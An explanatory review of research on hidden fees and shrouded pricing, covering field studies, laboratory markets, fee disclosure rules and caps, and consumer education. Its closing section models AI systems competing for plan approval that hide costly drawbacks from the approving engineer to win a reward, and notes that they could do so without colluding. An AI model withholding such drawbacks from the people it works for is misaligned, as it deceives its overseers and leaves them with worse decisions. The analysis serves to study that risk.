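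### Do buyers learn, and do they punish sellers?

StubHub's most experienced users also spent more when they saw the fee late. The increase was 15 percent for the 6 percent of visitors with at least ten recorded visits, compared with about 22 percent for new visitors. This gap may not be due to learning from experience, since frequent visitors could differ from others in income or in how much they like live events.

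The switch to showing fees late, at checkout, in September 2015 gave Blake and colleagues a cleaner comparison between buyers who had already seen late fees during the experiment and buyers who were seeing them for the first time. Both groups spent about the same over the next three months, so earlier experience with late fees apparently didn't make buyers more careful.

In Turkey, both kinds of message stopped having a measurable effect about two months after the campaign ended. Customers who had overdrawn in the previous year responded much like those who hadn't, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. The credit card customers Agarwal and colleagues followed learned to avoid fees, but they also forgot. Customers may learn more from paying a fee than from reading a message, particularly since they can overdraw without deciding to borrow.

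Some people who pay a lot in hidden charges may do so knowingly. Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues (2015), in *Unshrouding Effects on Demand for a Costly Add-on*, cite evidence that a small number of repeat overdrafters pay most overdraft charges. They also note that many American account holders say they would pay the going fee of $25 to $30 to cover even a small overdraft. If these customers mean it, a bank's overdraft revenue is a poor measure of what it earns from naive buyers.

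Buyers who feel cheated could also shop elsewhere or warn others. In *Shrouded Prices and Firm Reputation* (2021), Chiles argues that this may offset part of the short-term gain from hidden charges. The paper uses data from two large travel websites to study hotels that introduced resort fees. In the earlier dissertation, the size of a hotel's resort fee appeared unrelated to its ratings. So if guests mark hotels down for these fees, a hotel that already charges one risks little by raising it.

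StubHub's customers showed no sign of punishing it for revealing its fee late. Buyers who had seen the fee late during the experiment were 3.3 percent less likely than other buyers to stop using the site over the following year. They may have learned from their purchase that the site was fast and reliable, which could have outweighed any annoyance about the fee. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance among customers who had logged in before the experiment, whether or not they bought anything during it.

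## Do competing sellers keep hiding costs in experiments?

StubHub could hide its fee from half of its visitors, but it couldn't run the whole ticket market once with hidden fees and once without. When a real market has hidden fees and high prices, nobody can observe what the same sellers would have charged if hiding had been impossible. Experimenters can run the same laboratory market with and without the chance to hide. They also set every seller's costs and every buyer's tastes, so they know which offer is best and how much a buyer loses by missing it.

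### A market for phones

*Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2021) simulates an online shop in the laboratory. In each market, six participants sold imaginary phones to ten others for 20 periods. All participants earned points, which they later exchanged for money. A basic phone cost its seller 5 points to supply. Each buyer could buy one phone per period, and any seller could supply all ten buyers, so competition could be fierce.

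Sellers could add up to six features to a phone. Each feature had a price, and its value was the same for every buyer. Buyers had to take all the features of the phone they chose. They saw the headline prices at once, but had to click on a phone to see its features, and each click showed only one. A click took at least two seconds, and each second of shopping cost 0.1 points. At two seconds per click, checking all 36 features in a market where every phone had six would cost 7.2 points, less than the 8 points that each buyer received at the start of a period.

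The instructions told buyers about the features, so these buyers were not naive and could miss a charge only by deciding not to look for it.

The same participants then traded for ten more periods. The only change was that the computer displayed each phone's net value, which is the value of its features minus everything the buyer would pay. Sellers could still add features, but they could no longer hide a bad deal.

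Fehr and Wu also varied what the features cost to supply. In six markets, features cost half what they were worth to buyers. In five, features became more expensive as sellers added more, and were no longer worth adding once their total value reached 30 points. In the last six, features cost what they were worth, so they only made the phone more complicated.

### Where features add value

When the computer displayed net values, buyers received 83 percent of the possible gains from trade in the first period and 97 percent from the sixth period on. When buyers had to search and features added value, they received only 11 percent at first. Their share rose as sellers cut prices, then levelled off at about 68 percent from the thirteenth period on, with sellers keeping nearly all the rest.

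Fehr and Wu attribute 58 percent of the buyers' loss to high prices, since even the best phone sold for well above its cost. Another 37 percent came from buyers choosing a worse phone than the best available, and 5 percent from sellers adding an inefficient number of features. In a typical period, more than half the buyers didn't choose the best phone, and they didn't get better at finding it.

This breakdown leaves out the time buyers spent searching and the purchases they failed to make. When Fehr and Wu included both, buyers in the last five periods ended up 43 percent below the maximum. Search time accounted for 18 percent of that larger loss, and missed purchases accounted for 7 percent.

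Sellers offered phones with the best features at the top of the list and the worst near the bottom, where buyers were least likely to look. Each seller chose the total value and total price of the features, and the computer divided both totals among them at random. Sellers who disliked the result could ask for another draw, and many did so repeatedly. Sellers also used more features than they needed. When a single feature could have provided all the extra value, the phone had 4.6 features on average. The ordering disappeared once the computer displayed net values, which is good evidence that sellers had arranged the features to mislead buyers.

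Fehr and Wu (2025), in a revised version of the paper, report that sellers expected buyers to look at 3.2 of the six phones on average, and at about half the features of a six-feature phone. Buyers looked at three phones or fewer almost 90 percent of the time, so sellers, if anything, overestimated how much buyers searched. In other markets that Fehr and Wu ran, where searching cost more, buyers looked at fewer phones and features, and sellers charged more for the features.

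### What the prices confirm and contradict

Headline prices fell for about ten periods and settled slightly below the 5-point cost of a basic phone. All the profit then came from features, whose prices stayed well above cost throughout. Most theories of hidden charges predict this pattern, including those of Gabaix and Laibson and of Ellison.

Sellers had more reason to cut the headline price than the price of the features, because buyers responded more to headline cuts. In the markets where features cost half their value, a phone with every feature created about 27 points of gains on average, and the seller's third of that was about 9 points. Each seller sold about 1.6 phones per period, so cutting a price by one point lost 1.6 points on phones that would have sold anyway. Fehr and Wu estimate that a one-point cut in the headline price sold about 0.17 more phones, which brought in 1.5 points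 and nearly offset that loss. The same cut in the price of the features sold only about 0.05 more phones and brought in less than half a point.

But sellers didn't charge as much for features as the theories predict. Gabaix and Laibson assume that a firm charges the maximum for a hidden add-on because nobody compares it, and Ellison derives a similar result. The features were worth 44 points to buyers and cost sellers 22, so sellers could have kept the entire difference, but they kept less than half. Buyers looked at one phone or none in 42 percent of cases, but at two or three in about 45 percent, which put some pressure on feature prices. Sellers also kept charging different prices for equally good phones, although they all had the same costs and all buyers valued the features equally.

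Competition didn't return the remaining profit to buyers through even lower headline prices, and the reason is less clear. Sellers were free to offer the basic phone for nothing. Heidhues and colleagues suggested that headline prices can have a floor because buyers suspect a catch when a price is very low. There are signs of this here, since the phone that buyers looked at first was, on average, more expensive than the cheapest one available.

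Buyers had some reason to be suspicious of low headline prices. For each point that one phone's headline price was below another's, its features were worth 0.43 points less to the buyer, net of what she paid for them. On average, the phone with the lower headline price was still the better deal, by more than half a point for each point of difference, though individual phones varied a great deal. Some buyers may also have clicked on a more expensive phone for no particular reason, so the evidence for a floor is indirect.

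The experiment doesn't test the curse of debiasing, because sellers couldn't tell buyers about a rival's features. They could only make their own phones simpler or cheaper. The results therefore support explanations based on search costs more directly than those based on naive buyers. They also show that sellers can keep profiting from what they hide for a long time, even when every buyer knows there is something to look for.

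### Where features only complicate the price

In the six markets where features cost exactly what they were worth, a seller lost nothing by offering a plain phone at a single price. Three of these markets stayed complicated anyway, with phones averaging about five features and sellers keeping 30 percent of the gains. In the other three, sellers gradually simplified their phones until the average offer had 2.3 features, and the average phone that buyers chose had 1.4.

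| Type of market | Number of markets | Buyers' share of possible gains in later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Features add value, net values displayed | 11 | 97% |
| Features add value, buyers must search | 11 | 68% |
| Features add nothing, phones stay complicated | 3 | about 70% |
| Features add nothing, phones become simple | 3 | 94% |

In the three markets that became transparent, buyers avoided complicated phones even when these were just as good as simpler ones, a tendency economists call complexity aversion. A seller that added two features without changing its phone's total value or price sold about one fewer phone per period. This gave sellers a reason to simplify, and buyers could then find the best phone almost every time.

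Complexity aversion can be a sensible shortcut. After the 20 periods, Fehr and Wu asked buyers how good a deal the features had been on phones with different numbers of features. Buyers correctly believed that more features meant a better deal when features added value and a worse deal when they added nothing.

This suggests that buyers learned from experience to avoid complicated phones, but learning can't be the full explanation, because buyers in the three markets that became transparent were already choosing simpler phones than the average offer in the first few periods. Beliefs averaged over all six markets also don't explain why only half of the markets changed. With three markets of each kind, a few unusually cautious buyers could have caused the difference.

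These results also seem to conflict with Heidhues and colleagues' conclusion that hidden charges are safest on wasteful products, since hiding in the laboratory was most stable when the extras were worth having. The difference probably lies in what buyers know. A naive buyer in Heidhues and colleagues' model never thinks about the hidden charge, so it can't put her off the product. Fehr and Wu's buyers knew that sellers could add features, and could avoid phones with many features once that looked like a bad sign.

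### Two sellers or four

Hiding persisted in most of these markets even with six sellers, although in Wenzel's model it becomes less common as firms are added. In *Shrouding add-on information*, Normann and Wenzel (2019) compared laboratory markets with two and four sellers. Each seller set a headline price and could take an action that mimicked the effects of hiding an add-on. In theory, both hiding and revealing were equilibria. Add-ons often ended up hidden in markets with two sellers, but not in those with four.

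The two experiments may have had different results because they differed in how one seller's openness affected the others. In Wenzel's model, each firm that reveals leaves fewer naive buyers for the firms that still hide, which gives those firms more reason to reveal too. In Fehr and Wu's market, a seller who offered a simple phone didn't make the other five any easier to understand. Experiments in which sellers choose how complicated to make their own offers also give little support to the idea that more competition helps. *Choosing not to compete* (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2017) cites one by Shchepetova in which markets with more firms had more complicated products and higher prices, and one by Kalaycı in which having more firms didn't increase complexity.

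Normann and Wenzel also found that sellers didn't hide costs more often when they met the same rivals repeatedly. But in markets with two sellers, being able to hide costs helped them keep headline prices high without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. If one seller undercut the other, the other could punish it by revealing the hidden costs.

The service contract from Heidhues and colleagues' model illustrates why this threat works. The contract costs $80 to supply, has a hidden surcharge of $70 and can't have a headline price below $60. Suppose two firms both charge $70 up front. Each makes $60 per sale and sells to half of the buyers, so it earns an average of $30 per buyer in the market. If one firm cuts its headline price to $69, it wins every buyer and earns $59 per buyer, a gain of $29.

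If its rival responds only by cutting its own price, both firms drop to the $60 floor and earn $25 each. The firm that cut first then earns $5 less per period than before, so it takes almost six periods to lose what it gained. If the rival reveals the surcharge instead, the firms compete on the total price and both earn nothing, so the first firm loses its gain in a single period. The threat to reveal is credible because a firm gains nothing by hiding a surcharge that its rival has already explained to everyone.

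So firms' ability to reveal the surcharge can harm buyers even when no firm reveals it. In this example, the threat of revealing keeps the total price at $140. Without that threat, ordinary competition between two firms that hid the surcharge would have reduced it to $130.

### Refusing to be comparable

A seller can also avoid competition by presenting an ordinary product in an unusual way, for example by quoting a price per portion when rivals quote a price per kilogram. Crosetto and Gaudeul studied this choice with 300 participants, who played as sellers in groups of three. All three products were equally good. The customers were 300 simulated buyers, with 100 favouring each brand and willing to pay up to one point more for it. Two of the sellers could switch to the third seller's format.

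Some simulated customers were "savvy". If two or more products shared a format, a savvy customer ignored brands and chose the cheapest of those products, unless one in another format was cheaper by a wide enough margin. A seller could therefore win the savvy customers by adopting the shared format and charging slightly less than its rival. Other customers stayed with their favourite brand unless a rival was more than one point cheaper.

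When sellers knew only their own sales and profits, savvy customers made the market more competitive, as one would expect. Sellers earned about 12 points less per period when 20 percent of customers were savvy than when none were, from a baseline of about 176. But when sellers could also see their rivals' past prices, formats and profits, the same share of savvy customers raised profit by about 25 points, from a baseline of about 186.

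Crosetto and Gaudeul explain the rise as tacit collusion. Each seller keeps its own format and a high price as long as the others do the same. Savvy customers make a price war more damaging, so sellers have more to lose by starting one. Sellers can keep this up only if they notice quickly when a rival changes its format or cuts its price, which could be why savvy customers reduced profits when sellers couldn't see each other.

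Formats account for only a small part of the profit. Because of brand loyalty, sellers earned most of it even when no customer cared about formats. All of them earned far less than the 500 points per period that three sellers charging the maximum price would have made. When 10 percent of customers were savvy, letting sellers see each other hardly changed profit.

Sellers with full information also used the shared format about 11 percentage points more often when 20 percent of customers were savvy than when none were. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on keeping formats separate. Each combination of conditions had only one session of 30 people, so chance differences between sessions could also have affected the results.

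### Students and simulated customers

Most of Crosetto and Gaudeul's participants were students, and Fehr and Wu recruited theirs through two Zurich universities. Crosetto and Gaudeul acknowledge that students lack business experience and may be more reluctant than firms to earn more than others. But they point to earlier market experiments in which professional managers didn't behave systematically differently from students.

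Experiments with students may understate the difficulty buyers have with hidden costs. Fehr and Wu's participants only had to add and subtract single-digit numbers, and they practised for 20 periods. People choosing a mortgage have a harder calculation and far less practice. But the experiment's sellers were anonymous, so buyers couldn't return to one who had treated them well. Real firms can build a reputation for clear prices, although evidence from hotels and StubHub suggests that customers don't reliably punish firms that hide costs.

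Experimenters who use simulated customers can set the share of savvy buyers exactly, but these customers can't become more suspicious over time. Crosetto and Gaudeul describe an experiment in which Kalaycı and Potters found that sellers charged more when their buyers were people, whom complicated offers could confuse, than when the buyers were computers programmed to choose the best offer. They also describe a follow-up by Kalaycı, in which human buyers seemed to learn that complicated offers tended to be expensive, and this restrained sellers. Crosetto and Gaudeul's own simulated customers treated an unusual format as if it made the product 10 or 20 percent more expensive, and that figure stayed fixed however high prices rose. Sellers might have found it harder to keep their offers difficult to compare if their customers had been human.

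## What happens when hidden costs are disclosed, capped or explained to buyers?

Sellers in many of these laboratory markets kept hiding costs despite competition, and StubHub went back to hiding its fee while its rivals hid theirs. A law can require all sellers to show the full price, or it can limit what they all charge. Governments can also teach buyers to expect hidden costs. Whether these measures save buyers money depends largely on how sellers then set their other prices.

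### Showing the full price

Since May 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to include all mandatory fees in any price they display, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC Prioritizes Hidden Fees in Rental Housing Markets* (2026). Sellers can leave out taxes and shipping if they disclose them before asking for payment. The FTC had originally proposed a rule for the whole economy. In January 2026 it took a first step towards a rule for rental housing, shortly after the property manager Greystar agreed to pay $24 million to settle claims that its advertised rents left out mandatory monthly fees.

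California, Minnesota, Virginia, Massachusetts, Colorado and Oregon go further, with laws that apply to most industries, and Connecticut's was due to take effect in July 2026. The EU and the UK also require transparent prices. These rules generally govern how sellers present prices, not how much they charge. The California Attorney General's Office, in *SB 478*, describes the state's law as a price transparency bill that leaves businesses free to set their own prices.

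In theory, the effect of such a rule depends on whether firms were using the hidden revenue to lower their advertised prices or keeping it as profit. The hotels that charged $80 for a room plus a $20 compulsory cleaning fee would advertise $100, and their guests would pay the same as before. The rule would help only travellers who would have stayed home if they had known the full price. But the two firms that sold a service contract for $60 plus a $70 surcharge made a $50 profit on each sale. If they had to advertise the total, competition would lower it to the $80 cost, and each buyer would save $50.

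The rules also leave out most add-ons, because they cover only fees that every buyer must pay. Colorado's law, for example, doesn't require sellers to include charges that depend on what the buyer selects. A hotel can still say little about the price of parking, and it has a new reason to replace compulsory fees with optional ones.

### Cleaning fees in London

Airbnb began showing full prices to European users several years before the FTC's rule. In July 2018 the European Commission demanded that the company display its fees transparently. From January 2019, people searching from inside the EU saw a total price per night that included the cleaning fee, while people elsewhere still saw the nightly rate first. In *Cleanin' It Up*, Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026) studied how London hosts responded.

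Hosts whose guests came mostly from the EU had the strongest reason to lower their cleaning fees, but the effect was small. An earlier and fuller version of the study, *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms* by Tran, Madio and colleagues (2024), shows that cleaning fees rose overall, but by about £0.65 less where EU guests were common, a difference of 1 to 2 percent of the average fee. Fees in London also fell by about 4 percent relative to New York, where local hosts and guests still didn't see full prices.

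Nightly prices changed more. About 27 percent of London listings never had a cleaning fee, and many of these began to look cheaper by comparison. Suppose one flat costs £100 a night with no fee, a similar one costs £95 plus a £30 fee, and guests usually stay for three nights. While the fee is hidden, the first flat looks £5 a night more expensive. Once the website shows full prices, the second flat is listed at £105 a night and the first looks £5 cheaper. Tran and colleagues identified the quarter of listings that gained most from this kind of change. The hosts of those listings raised nightly prices by about £8, or 6 to 7 percent, relative to other hosts.

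Tran and colleagues think that these hosts had overlooked their competitors' fees, and raised their prices when they saw what others really charged. The hosts may instead have been responding to guests who now recognised a bargain. But if higher demand were the whole explanation, the experienced hosts whom Airbnb calls Superhosts should have raised their prices too, and they did not. Airbnb later began showing the full price before taxes by default in California, and the travel news site Skift noted that this would also help hosts see what competing properties cost.

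A guest who already avoided cleaning fees could therefore end up paying more because of the new display. According to a summary by UNLV, one researcher's university, higher nightly rates led to fewer bookings in some cases. But the results don't establish that the average stay became more expensive. The hosts who raised their prices weren't necessarily the ones who held down their fees, so the two effects can't simply be added.

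Yang (2026) studied how hosts responded to California's law, and Jin, Wagman and Xing (2026) studied price transparency in short-term rentals. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) summarises both as showing that full-price rules shift fee revenue instead of eliminating it. This is the expected result where competition had already returned most of the fees to buyers through lower headline prices.

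### Limiting the charge itself

Critics of caps usually object that sellers will raise another price instead, and in Gabaix and Laibson's model they do. If 60 percent of hotel guests are naive and the law limits the $20 charge for extras to $18, revenue from extras falls from $12 to $10.80 per guest, so the room price rises from $88 to $89.20. Naive guests save $0.80 and sophisticated guests pay $1.20 more, which leaves the average amount paid per guest unchanged.

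A stricter cap can stop hotels from hiding the charge. With a limit of $16, hotels hide it only if more than 62.5 percent of guests are naive, up from 50 percent, so these hotels would reveal it and charge $90 for a room and $10 for extras. The average guest would gain, because nobody would spend effort avoiding the extras.

The US CARD Act of 2009 provides a large test of whether banks recover lost fee income in other ways. From February 2010, banks could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if the customers had agreed to such fees in advance. From August, late fees could usually be no more than $25, or $35 if the customer had also paid late in the previous six months. Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer cards with exempt small-business cards, using data on 160 million accounts, and found that customers with low credit scores saved the most.

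| Credit score | Fall in fees, as a share of balances | Saving per account per year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | 5.3 points | $57.69 |
| 660 or above | 0.5 points | $7.59 |
| All accounts | 1.6 points | $22.58 |

The overall figure implies savings of $11.9 billion a year across all US credit card debt. Most of the reduction for customers with low credit scores came from over-limit fees. Banks still let many customers exceed their limits but stopped charging them for it. Late fees fell, then partly rebounded as customers paid late again and banks could charge them $35. Customers didn't pay late more often when the fee fell, which suggests that few had been thinking about it.

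For customers with low credit scores, Agarwal and colleagues' preferred estimate of the share of lost fees that returned as interest is −9 percent, which is close to zero given the margin of error. They could rule out a recovery of more than 61 percent with 95 percent confidence. Huang and Xiao cite this study when they say that 66 percent of fees moved into other prices after real regulation, but that figure is above the study's margin of error.

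Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks made up the lost fees elsewhere. Income from merchants stayed flat as a share of purchases, and neither credit limits nor balances fell noticeably. But the margin of error is wide enough that banks could have recovered half of the lost fees. The method also couldn't detect a rise in interest rates that applied equally to consumer and small-business cards, which most banks issue through the same division. The data end in 2012, so slower changes, such as banks leaving the market, wouldn't show up.

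According to Agarwal and colleagues, a cap lowers the total cost to customers only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook at least some of the fee. If competition had already pushed the total price down to cost, banks would have to replace the lost revenue. If customers noticed every charge, a bank could replace a dollar of fees with a dollar of interest without losing customers. Neither seems to have been true of credit cards. The result may not apply to other charges, though, since banks recovered about 30 percent of the revenue they lost to a separate cap on the fees merchants pay for debit card transactions.

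The CARD Act also required monthly statements to show the total cost of making only minimum payments and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of accounts paying roughly that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year, less than 0.5 percent of what the fee limits saved. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many people who bank online rarely open their statements, and because the disclosure concerned the cost of slow repayment rather than fees.

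### Why a cap can make comparison easier

Even a cap higher than any firm's current charge can lower prices. Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi (2021), in *Browsing versus Studying*, show this in a model where buyers are rational but have limited attention. A buyer first sees one firm's headline price. She can then study that firm's additional charges or look at one rival's headline price, but not both.

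Suppose a service contract costs $80 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer. If she signs without studying the charges, the firm can add whatever it likes, so she has to study them. Studying them leaves her unable to compare firms, so each firm can charge her the full $100, perhaps $90 up front and $10 in additional charges.

Now suppose the law limits additional charges to $30. The cap helps the buyer even though the firms were charging only $10, because she now knows the most that a firm can add. She can safely skip the small print and compare headline prices. Competition pushes the headline price down to $50. With the maximum additional charge, she pays $80 in total and saves $20.

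A cap on the total price wouldn't have this effect. Under a $95 cap, a firm with a low headline price could still add charges until the total reached $95. Buyers would still have to study the small print, and firms would charge them $95. To have this effect, the law must limit the charges that buyers don't see, even though buyers care only about the total.

The same reasoning applies to product safety, where a firm can save money by making a product less safe in ways the buyer can't see. But the harm to the buyer can exceed the firm's savings, and a lenient safety standard may then fail to produce competition. Another option is to require every firm to offer a basic version with no additional charges and to let buyers refuse any extras. Buyers who want only the basic version can then compare prices without reading about the extras.

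Heidhues and colleagues found no direct evidence that buyers give up comparing offers to study individual ones. The closest example comes from Massachusetts, which set minimum coverage levels for plans on its health-insurance exchange in 2010. Buyers then became more sensitive to the plans' financial terms. Their model predicts this, but it could also have happened because the plans became more alike and so easier to compare.

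European law on unfair contract terms resembles the kind of limit the model supports. It prohibits standard terms that are both too unclear or surprising and too unfavourable to the consumer, but it applies to individual terms, not the whole deal. *Consumer Protection in Economies with Limited Attention* (Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi, 2025) extends the analysis to an economy with many markets, where limits on harm after purchase reduce the attention consumers need to make a worthwhile purchase.

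### Teaching some of the buyers

Educating buyers leaves sellers free to set their own prices, so buyers who don't learn about a hidden cost can pay more, as some hotel guests did. In an example from Kőszegi, all buyers are naive at first and pay $50. After half of them learn about the hidden cost, those who are still naive pay $75, while the others bear a cost of $35.

These figures are for a product that costs $50 to supply and has a hidden $50 add-on. The add-on costs nothing to supply and takes $10 worth of effort to avoid. When everyone buys the add-on, competition reduces the price of the base good to zero. When only half buy it, the add-on brings in an average of $25 per customer, so the base good must cost $25. Naive buyers then pay $75 in total, while the others pay $25 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the add-on. The average burden, including effort, rises from $50 to $55.

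Each buyer still has a good reason to learn, because avoiding the add-on saves her $40 whatever the others do. But if just over 20 percent of buyers were still naive, each naive buyer would pay almost $90. Firms reveal the cost only when the naive share falls below 20 percent, and everyone then pays $50 again.

The effect of a campaign also depends on whether firms can sort buyers and advertise a cheap add-on only to those who seem sophisticated. Kosfeld and Schüwer analyse a case with the same ratio of avoidance cost to add-on price. In their case, a campaign teaches 40 percent of naive buyers, and firms that sort buyers classify 70 percent of each type correctly. The table uses their formulas to calculate the average effort wasted per buyer in Kőszegi's example.

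| Naive share before and after the campaign | Waste if firms can't sort buyers | Waste if firms can sort buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 15% | $7.50 to $0 | $2.25 to $2.55 |
| 50% to 30% | $5.00 to $7.00 | $5.00 to $2.10 |
| 80% to 48% | $2.00 to $5.20 | $2.00 to $5.20 |

When a quarter of buyers are naive, the campaign eliminates the waste if firms can't sort buyers, but slightly increases it if they can. When half are naive, the campaign helps only if firms can sort buyers. When 80 percent are naive, it increases the waste in both cases. A regulator would therefore need to know how many buyers are naive, how many a campaign would reach and how much firms know about their customers.

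Kosfeld and Schüwer doubt that most campaigns to inform buyers would reach enough people. They cite Choi and colleagues' experiment with index funds, in which more than 80 percent of participants overlooked the fees. A government could instead pay firms to reveal the add-on's price and sell it cheaply to everyone. Sophisticated buyers would then have no reason to spend effort avoiding it. Paying the buyers would not reduce that wasted effort.

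### When buyers choose whether to learn

Customers can also work out their mistake without a campaign. In Balzer and Young's model, a monopolist holds back so that fewer of them do. A campaign can weaken that restraint if it mainly reaches the people who would have worked out the mistake most easily.

Suppose a lender has no competitors and earns exactly what each naive borrower loses. Understanding the contract requires $20 worth of effort for 60 percent of borrowers and $45 worth for the other 40 percent. If the lender takes $20 from each borrower, nobody studies the contract, and it earns $20 per borrower. If it tries to take $45, the first group studies the contract and avoids the loss, so the lender earns only 0.4 × $45 = $18 per borrower and is better off taking $20.

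Suppose a campaign teaches a third of the first group, or 20 percent of all borrowers. Taking $20 from everyone else would now earn the lender only $16 per borrower, so it takes $45 instead and earns $18. The rest of the first group put in $20 worth of effort each to protect themselves, and the second group lose $45 each. The average loss rises from $20 to $26, even though the share of borrowers who understand the contract has risen from zero to 60 percent.

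A successful policy can also reduce the number of people who understand the contract. Suppose the two groups are the same size. The lender then earns more by taking $45, and half of the borrowers study the contract to avoid this. If a clearer explanation reduces the effort that the second group needs from $45 to $35, the lender earns more by taking only $20 from everyone. The average loss, including the effort of studying, falls from $32.50 to $20, but nobody studies the contract. A regulator who measured success by testing borrowers' knowledge would conclude that the explanation had failed.

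Balzer and Young show that warning borrowers after they sign a contract can also leave them worse off overall, even though the warning works. Borrowers who expect a warning have less reason to study the contract beforehand, and the lender may respond with harsher terms.

There is some evidence that people learn more when their mistakes are expensive. Balzer and Young cite a study of payday loans in which only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future, while the rest were right on average. Many people keep paying small charges for subscriptions they no longer value. But a subscription renews automatically, while a payday borrower has to decide to take out another loan, which gives her more chances to notice her mistake.

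## Does the argument carry over to AI systems competing to have a plan approved?

An AI system that proposes a plan resembles a seller if it gains when a person chooses its plan over others. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) recommends a similar arrangement for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some AI systems produce many different plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan as a set of limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. In Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the planning systems compete, and people choose a plan with the help of AI advisers.

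Suppose also that a system receives a reward whenever a person picks its plan. The reward could be a fee for the company that runs the system, or a training signal that makes similar plans more likely. The systems are then proposers, the person is the approver, and the theory of hidden costs may apply to plans as it does to products. This extension is an inference from the theory, not a published theorem.

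### A database migration

Suppose a company wants to replace an old customer database with a new one that would be worth $100,000 to it. An engineer asks four AI systems for plans and will pick one. A typical plan moves everything to a cloud provider over a weekend for $40,000. Near the end, in technical language, it specifies the provider's own data format, which will add $60,000 to the cost of leaving the provider, as the company expects to do in a few years. It also omits a tested backup. Without one, there is a 5 percent chance of losing records worth $400,000, an average loss of $20,000.

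| In a market | In a contest between plans | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Headline price | The benefits and costs that the approver sees first | One weekend, $40,000 |
| Add-on | A risk that a forewarned approver can remove | Data loss, which a $5,000 tested backup prevents |
| Surcharge | A cost that comes with the plan | $60,000 to leave the provider |
| Naive buyer | An approver who compares only the headlines | Sees a plan that costs $40,000 |
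| Sophisticated buyer | An approver who assumes the worst about anything missing | Orders a backup and allows for the cost of leaving |
| Profit on a sale | The reward for winning | A fee or a training signal |

The plan really costs $120,000 on average, or $105,000 with a backup. Either way, the company would do better to keep its old database. Drexler suggests that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", but this plan could be clear about every hour of the weekend and still make it hard to find what happens afterwards.

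### When would a proposer reveal the drawbacks?

Suppose the reward for winning is fixed, losing earns nothing and revealing is free. Let s be a proposer's chance of winning while all proposers hide the drawbacks, and r its chance if it reveals them. If the reward is R, hiding earns sR on average and revealing earns rR. A proposer therefore hides if

s ≥ r.

The size of the reward cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether a proposer reveals hidden drawbacks. This condition resembles the Shrouding Condition, in which a firm that reveals them can win every buyer but earns less on each. Here, revealing them changes a proposer's chance of winning but not the reward for winning.

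If the four plans look equally good, s is 0.25. Suppose one proposer has a clean plan, with the same headline cost as the others but an open data format and a tested backup. If it explains what is wrong with the other plans, the engineer will probably choose its plan, so r might be 0.9 and the proposer reveals the problems.

Now suppose all four plans share the drawbacks. An engineer who learned about them would keep the old database, so r is zero and all four proposers hide them. Even with 100 proposers, each would still hide the drawbacks, because a 1 percent chance of winning is better than no chance.

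| Situation | s | r | What the proposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the only clean plan among four | 0.25 | 0.9 | Reveals |
| It has the only clean plan, but the engineer rarely believes warnings | 0.25 | 0.18 | Hides |
| All four plans share the drawbacks, and the engineer can decline them all | 0.25 | 0 | Hides |
| All 100 plans share the drawbacks, and the engineer can decline them all | 0.01 | 0 | Hides |
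| All four plans share the drawbacks, and the engineer must pick one | 0.25 | 0.25 | Gains nothing either way |

More competition can still help if r is above zero. A proposer with an r of 0.3 would hide against one rival, when s is 0.5, but reveal against three. A proposer also has more reason to speak if its clean plan looks expensive. If the plan cost $70,000 and the engineer would pick it only 5 percent of the time on headline costs, the proposer would reveal even to raise that chance to 10 percent.

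The proposers can keep drawbacks hidden without cooperating. To prevent AI systems from colluding, Drexler suggests giving them opposing roles, training them differently and limiting their communication. These measures would make a secret agreement harder. But when all the plans share a drawback, each proposer stays silent about it because mentioning it would reduce its own chance of winning. Opposing roles help more if they include critics whose reward doesn't depend on the engineer approving a plan, since those critics don't have this reason to stay silent.

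A proposer can also reveal only what it knows. Firms can usually look up their rivals' products, but an AI system may not see the other plans. It could still tell the engineer to ask each proposer what leaving the provider would cost. A system isn't shrouding a risk if it doesn't know about it.

### One approver instead of many buyers

The curse of debiasing is weaker when a single person approves the plan. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, an informed guest stays at the hotel with expensive extras because naive guests pay for part of her room. A single approver gets no such subsidy. Once the engineer knows the drawbacks, the weekend plan costs $105,000 even with a backup, so she prefers a clean plan for $70,000.

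A milder form of the problem remains when precautions are cheap. Suppose the weekend plan had no lock-in and cost only $45,000 with a backup. If the proposer of the $70,000 plan warned the engineer about data loss, she would order a backup and still choose the weekend plan. So that proposer keeps quiet, and an engineer who picks the weekend plan without the warning bears $60,000 on average instead of $45,000. But here the weekend plan is the better choice for an informed engineer because it is cheaper even with the backup.

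The full curse can return when a vendor serves many customers. Suppose a migration costs cloud providers $70,000 to carry out, and 60 percent of customers later pay $50,000 in charges because they can't easily move their data. Competition then lowers the headline price to $40,000. A careful customer avoids the later charges by spending $10,000 to keep a copy in an open format, so she pays $50,000 in total. If a rival's AI system explained the lock-in to her and proposed a transparent migration for $70,000, she would still choose the $40,000 plan because her total would be lower.

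### What a fixed reward changes

In one respect, a contest between plans favours openness more than a market does. The winning proposer receives the whole reward even if its plan is only slightly better than the next one. The proposer with the best plan therefore has more reason to disclose hidden costs than a seller with no profit margin.

This advantage disappears if the same vendor gains from several of the plans. A vendor that runs three of the four proposers, and is rewarded if any of them wins, has a 75 percent chance of earning the reward while all the drawbacks stay hidden. It would let its one plan without a hidden drawback expose the drawbacks of the others only if that raised its chance.

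A fixed reward also has a disadvantage, because a proposer earns as much from a bad plan as from a good one. *Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) contains perhaps the closest published model. Each of several advisers has a project whose value only that adviser knows. Each tells a decision maker whether its project is good or bad, and she accepts one project or none. If she accepts none, all the advisers draw new projects and try again. The adviser whose project she accepts earns its true value, and the others earn nothing.

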